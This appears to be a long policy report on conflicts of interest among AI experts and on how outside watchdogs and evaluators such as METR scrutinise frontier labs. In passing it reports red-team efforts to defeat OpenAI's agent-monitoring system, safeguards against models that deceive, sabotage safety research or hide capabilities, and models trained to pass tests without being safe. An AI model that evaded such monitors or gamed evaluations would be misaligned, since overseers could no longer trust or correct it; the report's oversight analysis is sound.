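The German newspapers offer some evidence that a dramatic event can lead journalists to quote better-informed people. In early 2023 they mostly quoted people who used chatbots or felt their effects. That changed around the time of the March 2023 open letter, signed by Bengio and Russell, that called for a six-month pause. In April, people who build AI made up 35% of those quoted and people offering moral expertise 18%, while users and others affected by AI fell to 15%. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter led journalists to treat AI as a technology that needed expert assessment. But the change did not seem to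 last, and the builders who gained most from it often worked for companies with products to sell.

Researchers could test whether resignations displace technical reporting by comparing newspaper coverage of similar safety papers published at different times. Suppose a lab's paper on one model appears in a quiet week and 12 articles about it quote an independent expert, while its paper on the next model appears during a famous resignation and only four do. The resignation might explain the difference, but the second model might also have been less interesting. With 20 or 30 such pairs from several labs, differences between the models would matter less, and a consistent gap would be hard to explain any other way.

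## Who pays the AI experts outside the labs?

Public bodies and nonprofits fund about half of the papers at leading AI conferences, and technology companies fund at least a tenth. Work on AI safety depends much more heavily on one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. One of its founders was an early investor in Anthropic. An expert who has left a lab, or never joined one, can therefore still have a financial reason to be careful about what she says.

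*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) traced the funders that authors acknowledged in 49,811 conference papers. Industry's share rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year covered. These shares are minimums because some authors don't acknowledge their funders.

### Company grants

The share is much higher when grants from a professor's whole career are counted. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked the published CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could identify funding sources for 149, of whom 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among those who had written about AI ethics, the share was 58% (19 of 33).

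The other 118 professors had published too little about their funding to be classified. The overall share would be 29% if none of them had taken company money and 73% if all of them had. Among professors who worked on AI of any kind, 48 of 83 (58%) had company funding, the same share as among those who wrote about ethics, so the figures don't suggest that companies singled out ethicists. The data come from four rich universities in 2020, and most of the companies on the list were not frontier labs.

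Abdalla and Abdalla compare these grants with those of the tobacco industry's research council, which boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent science. Its lawyers rejected proposals that treated nicotine as addictive, and it paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. A scientist could do honest work with such a grant and still help the industry. Documents from later lawsuits exposed the council's motives. Abdalla and Abdalla have no comparable documents from technology companies, and they don't claim that the companies are deliberately trying to influence academics.

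Some evidence suggests a similar pattern in research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About half had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. The companies may have steered researchers towards users' behaviour, or researchers who already studied it may have been more likely to seek company data.

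Nobody seems to have checked whether AI has an equivalent pattern, with plenty of company-funded work on how criminals misuse models and little on how labs decide to release them. *Studying People to Study AI* notes that OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants mainly supported technical work, but a British government programme also favoured technical work.

### Computing credits, consulting and joint posts

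Companies also give researchers credits to run experiments on their models or cloud computers. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) found that papers acknowledging such credits were less likely to use "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and inspect. The credits may not have changed anyone's choice, since a researcher who already wants to study ChatGPT is more likely to apply for credits from OpenAI. But a researcher who relies on credits could lose her project if the company disliked her findings and didn't renew her credits.

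Some studies need very little computing. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) cost about $70 in model access, which a Swiss public grant covered.

Consulting can restrict an expert more than a grant does, because the contract may include an NDA. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted consulting, internships, past jobs and student funding, 32 of the 33 AI ethics professors had a tie to a tech company. This measure would treat a professor who advises Google every month the same as one who had a summer job there as a student.

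The public can easily miss that an academic also works for a company, because a newspaper may mention only the university. The faculty of Toronto's Vector Institute, which got about a third of its money from industry, included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Company and university researchers also often write papers together. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found at least one industry author on 28% of papers about language technology, but only 3% had no academic author.

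### Shares kept after leaving

Former employees who keep their shares, as Jacob Coxon did at OpenAI, have a reason to avoid saying anything that would lower the lab's value. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, and had slipped towards $1 trillion by 28 November. If the value had fallen all the way to $1 trillion, a former employee's $1 million holding would have shrunk to about $570,000 in nine days.

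Selling the shares would end the conflict, but many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants and advises wealthy donors. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so it relies on Coefficient Giving to find and assess projects.

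In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. For 2026 its staff expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The two figures may not cover the same programmes, but funding is clearly growing very fast.

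Coefficient Giving gave a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which OpenAI later brought in to help analyse the Hugging Face break-in (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). It is also the main funder of the news site Transformer. Politico reported in 2023 that Coefficient Giving was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The same donor may therefore have paid for the researcher who investigates an incident, the reporter who writes about it and the aide who briefs a senator on it.

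Coefficient Giving has several links to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company early, though a spokesperson said he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Carlsmith and Karnofsky now work at Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to disclose certain close relationships internally. That helps their managers handle conflicts of interest, but it doesn't inform a legislator who hears from a grantee. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships in 2017.

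### What Anthropic's share sale could change

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price. If they gave 1% of that to AI safety, it would exceed the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to move from Good Ventures into AI in 2026. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches its 5,300 employees' equity donations with its own shares.

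The matching shares are "Class N" stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that they carry no ordinary voting rights but otherwise have nearly the same rights as the shares sold to the public. A charity that kept such shares could not vote against Anthropic's managers but would gain whenever the share price rose. It could avoid this conflict of interest by selling the shares promptly.

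In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, about a third of the pledge's value at the share sale. The Next Web argues that funding for independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the labs' valuations. If so, a law that sharply reduced Anthropic's value would also reduce funding for the groups that campaigned for the law.

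Much of the money may never reach AI safety groups. The founders' pledge isn't legally binding, and many employees are likely to give to global health or animal welfare instead.

### Does one funder shape the field?

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal alone can't show this, because funders turn down many applicants for other reasons. Her claim would have stronger support if Coefficient Giving regularly rejected groups that wanted to halt AI development while funding similar groups that did not.

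A milder criticism is that people who share a funder come to share its assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography that found close-knit networks in the field and a risk of intellectual monoculture. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends philanthropic funding for a group that would monitor labs, but warns that AI safety donors have their own views about which dangers matter and how soon they will arrive. These donors could fund dozens of groups that freely criticise every lab but rarely question the donors' views.

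Members of the movement worry about this too. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that a dominant funder can create a "party line" and leave everyone vulnerable if it fails. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* reports that some think tanks outside the United States have avoided Coefficient Giving's money because they don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

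Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it provides a large share of the field's philanthropic money and has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". It also said that many of its top grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any one source. But its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He argued that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, and that regulators could later hire the people these groups train.

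Grantees have adopted different rules on taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR accepts no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. Transformer's publisher refuses donations from frontier AI companies and, currently, from their employees. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from lab employees.

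Even a strict rule may be hard to apply, because many donors give through donor-advised funds, which can pass on money without naming the giver. Anthropic already works with providers of such funds.

Transformer published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving, its main funder, which is modest evidence that a grantee can criticise the organisation. Some prominent safety researchers have also broken with Anthropic. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI and co-founded the standards group Guidelight, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". His remark shows that the field disagrees about Anthropic, but similar criticism from several groups that get most of their funding from Coefficient Giving would be better evidence of their independence.

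### Other funders with an interest

Money from a rival can also bias research. Google once questioned the Campaign for Accountability's work because Oracle, which stood to gain from damage to Google, had funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that critics use the same argument against academics with Google grants. The Campaign for Accountability runs the Tech Transparency Project, the source of the earlier findings on industry ties among participants in a congressional roundtable. Readers can check those findings against the list of participants, but they should still know about Oracle's funding.

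The OpenAI Foundation has a much closer tie to a lab than Coefficient Giving does. It formally controls OpenAI, and a 26% stake in the company makes up most of its assets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. A university institute with a large grant from the foundation would in effect depend for its budget on the same body that controls a lab's biggest decisions.

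It also matters whether donors to groups that oppose regulation, such as the Abundance Institute, own AI shares, would profit from weaker rules, or can stop a report. Outsiders often can't find out, because American charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, which makes it easier to criticise than a funder that reveals nothing.

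### What disclosure rules require

| Rule | Who must disclose | What it covers | How far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | Authors | Competing interests, including private funding | 3 years |
| *PNAS* | Authors | Competing interests, including private funding | 4 years |
| *Science* | Authors | Competing interests, including private funding | 5 years |
| US House "Truth in Testimony" rule | Witnesses from outside government | Related federal grants and contracts, foreign government payments, and senior roles in interested organisations | 3 years for grants and payments |

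A professor whose OpenAI grant ended three and a half years ago would have to disclose it in *PNAS* but not in *Nature*. If she testified to the House, she would not have to disclose even a current OpenAI grant, because the House's disclosure rule was written to reveal government money. The Senate has no equivalent rule that applies to all its committees.

Journals' rules are stricter, but authors often don't follow them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of the social media papers had industry ties that required disclosure, but only 20% disclosed any industry tie. Of the papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Some authors may not have realised that a past collaboration counted.

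*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests that journals audit old papers and that reporters routinely ask scientists whether they have received industry money or resources. Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that disclosure is enough and favour cutting most financial ties between companies and academics. But they acknowledge that critical research on the companies' systems is almost impossible without the companies' permission, so cutting every tie could leave academics with less to study.

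### A witness with shares and a donor

Suppose a former Anthropic engineer owns $2 million of the company's shares and runs a nonprofit that tests AI models. The nonprofit spends $5 million a year, of which $3 million comes from a donor who also owns Anthropic shares. A House committee asks her about a bill that she thinks would reduce Anthropic's value by 10%.

If the bill passed, she would lose $200,000. But one witness rarely decides whether a bill passes. If her testimony raised its chance of passing by one percentage point, her expected loss would be $2,000. If her testimony also created a 5% chance that the donor would withdraw, the nonprofit's expected loss would be $150,000 a year. That money isn't hers, but it pays her and her colleagues. The grant gives her a much stronger reason to be careful than her shares do, though a reporter might ask about the shares first.

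Under the House rule, she would probably have to disclose that she runs the nonprofit, but not her shares or her donor. The disclosure form in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* is a better model. It asks about funding, free computing or model access, past and present jobs, investments and relatives at companies with an interest in language models, whether or not the authors think these affected their work. For this witness, a useful statement would cover:

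| Tie | What she should disclose |
|---|---|
| Her old job | Her role, when she left, and any NDA or non-disparagement agreement still in force |
| Her shares | The company, their approximate value, and when she can sell them |
| The nonprofit's funding | That one donor provides 60% of its budget, and when the grant is due for renewal |
| The donor | Any stake in a lab that she knows of, and whether the donor can influence or delay her work |
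| Help from labs | Free computing, access to unreleased models, and any right to review her findings |
| Other ties | Recent consulting, and close relatives who work at a lab or own its shares |

She could also reduce the conflicts themselves. Selling her shares would remove the smaller one. To reduce the larger one, she could ask the donor for a five-year grant that can't be cancelled because of what she publishes or tells Congress.

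## Can outside watchdogs do the work of insider critics?

Outsiders can check whether a lab has kept its published promises, and check again months later, without risking their jobs. They are much worse at finding problems that nobody outside the lab has thought to ask about.

Outside watchdogs track how labs behave and publish what they find, relying mostly on public information. Third-party evaluators such as METR also see confidential material, but they usually have to accept limits on what they publish.

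### Two ways to grade a lab

The AI Safety Index, the source of the earlier comparison of contract terms, appears about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents, news reports and survey answers on nine companies until 3 June. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each of six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. The institute converted the grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

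| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | No |
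| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | No |

The five companies that answered the survey ranked highest, with an average score of 1.83, while the other four averaged 0.58. Disclosure itself may explain part of the gap, because ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and reviewers can't give credit for safeguards they don't know about. But companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it. Z.ai answered and Alibaba did not, yet their scores are almost identical, so answering doesn't guarantee a higher score.

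Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its fears. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. Readers can't easily judge whether a harsh reviewer pulled a company's average down, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

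*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is narrower, grading only the safety frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers, working at SaferAI, a group that studies how to manage AI risks, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, quotations and their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so anyone who thinks a score is unfair can check the passage and dispute it.

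Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. If one company scores 60% on audits and 10% on security, and another scores 20% and 50%, both average 35%, but a company that combined their best practices would score 55%. Combining the best practices from the real frameworks would score 54%, which makes it hard for a lab with 18% to argue that stronger promises are impractical.

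A legislator cannot learn from either score how a lab behaves when nobody is watching. Stelling and colleagues graded only the documents, so a lab that copied every good clause could score 54% even if it followed none of them, and a lab with careful but unwritten practices would score badly. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard they mention, looked at practices beyond the frameworks, but it was also compiled from outside the companies.

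Outsiders can learn more from a lab's public documents when the lab changes them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Someone comparing all four labs could see this pattern, while an employee at one of them might have noticed only her own company's change.

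### Grading how labs treat dissent

The index's governance grades cover how companies treat whistleblowers, and the institute gave Google DeepMind 9 out of 10 for exempting safety reports. It based that score on the company's own documents and statements. The public learned of the non-disparagement clause in DeepMind's London contracts only months later, from people who had signed it.

OpenAI's C for governance doesn't reflect the company's dismissal of the three safety researchers, because the institute stopped collecting evidence four months earlier. The next edition can take the dismissals into account, but someone who relied on the July grade when deciding whether to raise a concern at OpenAI would have been using old information.

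Scorecards can still make it harder for companies to forget a problem once insiders have exposed it. The institute published its first index in November 2024, six months after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements. The institute now asks the labs about such agreements, and if a company refuses to answer, the public can see that it refused.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its published safety framework, and therefore California's SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had said the model was its first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. At that level, its framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without them.

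Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for extended periods (long-range autonomy), and that this one could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

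The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model had already led global tests of autonomous work. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the framework and did not find it ambiguous. Encode's founder sits on the Future of Life Institute's review panel, so these watchdogs are not entirely separate from one another.

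California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public had only an allegation and a denial. Still, the Midas Project made a specific charge within about a week of the release, using only public documents. An outside group could not have made the same kind of charge a year earlier, because OpenAI's framework was then only a voluntary promise. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

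An insider could have supplied the missing evidence. If OpenAI's safety staff had written in January that the model would need the safeguards, the company's later reading of its framework would look like an excuse. If they had always understood the rule to apply only to models that also had autonomy, the Midas Project's case would be much weaker. Outsiders can compare a company's promise with its announcement, but they can't see how its employees understood the promise before it became inconvenient.

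### What METR learned inside Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic also let METR read the private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

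*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called it roughly two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A watchdog with only the public report could have questioned the estimate but could not have known that Anthropic was less certain in private.

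METR also made its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

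Private access made a large difference to this finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. That argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A professor or a watchdog project would not have had the data on those models, and an Anthropic engineer who published it would probably have broken her NDA.

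METR's access was still narrower than an employee's. Its staff did not try out the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Fifteen interviews would cover about 0.3% of the company's 5,300 employees, so METR depended on knowing whom to ask and on those people answering frankly.

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's findings may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had its own data and might have reached the same decision anyway.

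### Deeper access, more redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It had removed nothing from a review that METR staff published two weeks earlier, even though it had more power to redact that review.

| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten business days with the model | Could review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
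| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of research speed-up, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence redacted |

METR (2026) drafted the summary of the September test, and Anthropic then edited it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the October review, was relatively light, and its conclusions stayed the same. By then Anthropic had announced more generous terms. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff would get nearly the same access as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic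 would have no veto over their published risk analysis.

The comparison suggests that giving up a veto does not guarantee that the public will see more evidence. When evaluators see little that is secret, a company has little to redact. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of a checklist and longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but Sato, a METR employee, wrote that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions. The assessment of Anthropic's research went much deeper, and its conclusions depended heavily on material that readers could not see.

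METR won some protection against misleading redactions. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and to say whether a finding depended on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that table, readers might have assumed that all the evidence was public.

The evaluators said readers still had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". On one published measure, Anthropic's pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier rate. Different assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptic could reasonably settle on 1.4. METR may have had good reasons for a higher figure, but it could not show the sceptic all of them.

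Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping the details secret and that rivals could use them to speed up their own work. That is a serious argument if the danger is a race between labs. It would be less convincing for a redaction that hid only something embarrassing, and outsiders have to trust METR to notice the difference. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, and supports a suggestion by Kelsey Piper, the journalist who revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

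Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her personal view, offers another reason to publish evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" labs because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. A lab's training may have taught a model to pass the tests without making it safe. Financial auditors can keep a client's records confidential because they apply known standards. AI evaluators are still working out those standards, and other researchers can't correct their mistakes without seeing the evidence.

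### Have evaluators changed what labs do?

Outside watchdogs may have done the work of insider critics when they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. They also reported that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, the stages of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, though it might have made this change without the test.

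Evaluators also criticise labs that give them access. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic continued to work with METR after this criticism and later gave it more access.

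The February report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, but METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave it out. An evaluator can carefully answer the question it agreed to address without asking a more awkward one.

### What a lab can refuse

No general American law requires a lab to give METR access. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments. These companies also provide the access and free model use that METR needs for its research. xAI, which got an F in the July index, is not on the list. If access is voluntary, the companies that outsiders most need to inspect may be the least likely to agree.

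Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The rule is sensible, but an organisation that needs a lab's data for its main work depends on that lab even if it takes no money from it. METR, for example, would lose much more than one project if several labs stopped cooperating.

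Labs also have legitimate reasons to be careful about whom they let in, since each outsider who can read a lab's secrets is another person an attacker can target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and later tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Homewood and colleagues cite a worse case from banking, in which someone at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later used it to get into Capital One's customer data.

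The White House said on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. How much the public learns from these audits will depend on their terms. Homewood and colleagues, including the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, describe options that range from publishing a detailed report to disclosing nothing. In their "minimalist" version, a lab announces only that a review took place.

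They also distinguish between checking whether a company follows its safety framework and checking whether the framework is good enough. A lab with a weak framework could pass the first check every year. An auditor hired only to check compliance might have no reason to mention the weakness, whereas an employee or a campaigner could criticize the framework itself as well as any failure to follow it.

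### Insiders and watchdogs compared

| | Current or former employee | Watchdog using public documents | Evaluator with private access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Deep knowledge of some teams and decisions | Whatever labs publish or reveal in surveys | What the lab agrees to show |
| Speed | Can know at once, but may wait months to speak | Can respond within days | Usually weeks or months |
| Continuity | Knowledge starts to go out of date after leaving | Can repeat the same questions for years | Lasts while the lab cooperates |
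| Independence | Equity, friends and career may matter | Funders and its own convictions may matter | Funders and the need for future access may matter |
| Legal exposure | NDA, dismissal, sometimes a non-disparagement agreement | Lower if it uses only public facts | Bound by a confidentiality agreement |

Watchdogs have a clear advantage in tracking labs over time. William Saunders could tell the Senate what OpenAI's security was like when he worked there, but he can't say whether it has improved since. The Future of Life Institute can ask the same question every six months and compare the answers. It can also compare OpenAI with Google DeepMind, which few employees could do from first-hand knowledge.

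A group like the Midas Project also doesn't have to persuade anyone that it isn't bitter about an old job, because its motives matter little if it quotes a published promise correctly. A former employee who describes a private conversation needs the audience to trust both her memory and her honesty.

Evaluators have some of the advantages of both insiders and outside watchdogs, but they draw on the same small pool of people as the labs. Beth Barnes and Tom Cunningham came to METR from OpenAI, and Joe Benton left Anthropic to join it. Their experience should help them ask better questions. But a nonprofit with good access still needs people who have worked at labs, and some of them will have kept equity or friendships there.

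### Work that only insiders can do

An evaluator can request the results of a safety test but will not request a document it has no reason to think exists. OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing employees to mention the agreements themselves. A watchdog could have read everything the company published without learning that they existed, so someone who had seen them had to reveal them.

Insiders can also influence a decision before the lab makes it. An engineer who hears that her managers plan to skip a test can object the next day. METR may see the records weeks later if it asks for them, and the Midas Project may never learn that the test was planned. Even an evaluator working in the lab's offices will miss most of the meetings where staff make these decisions.

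Insiders are also needed to report what managers said and how they treated objections. Alex Turner could describe how Google handled his proposal for limits on military AI because he had written it and waited for a reply. METR found a gap between what Anthropic wrote privately and what it published, but only because the company gave it both versions. A lab that wanted to mislead evaluators would avoid putting the more damaging version in writing.

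An evaluator would also have more to lose than an employee from some disclosures. Suppose METR found something alarming that its agreement with a lab did not allow it to publish. If it published anyway, other labs might refuse to work with it, and it could lose the chance to find later problems. An employee who has already decided to leave the industry has less future access to protect, though she may face a lawsuit. Legal protection for evaluators who report serious dangers to the authorities would make this choice easier.

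Evaluators need insiders even when a lab cooperates, because someone has to explain what a chart means or tell them that a more revealing one exists. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak did this for METR before OpenAI dismissed him. If employees become afraid to answer freely, an evaluator may learn less even if it keeps all of its formal access.

Insiders could also help the public judge evidence that a lab has redacted. Many Anthropic employees have probably seen some of what METR could not publish. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which is useful, but he helps run the company and defended the redactions. An employee who had seen the same data and thought METR was wrong could say so without revealing any figures. An NDA would not normally forbid her from stating that opinion, but she might need her employer's approval to publish it.
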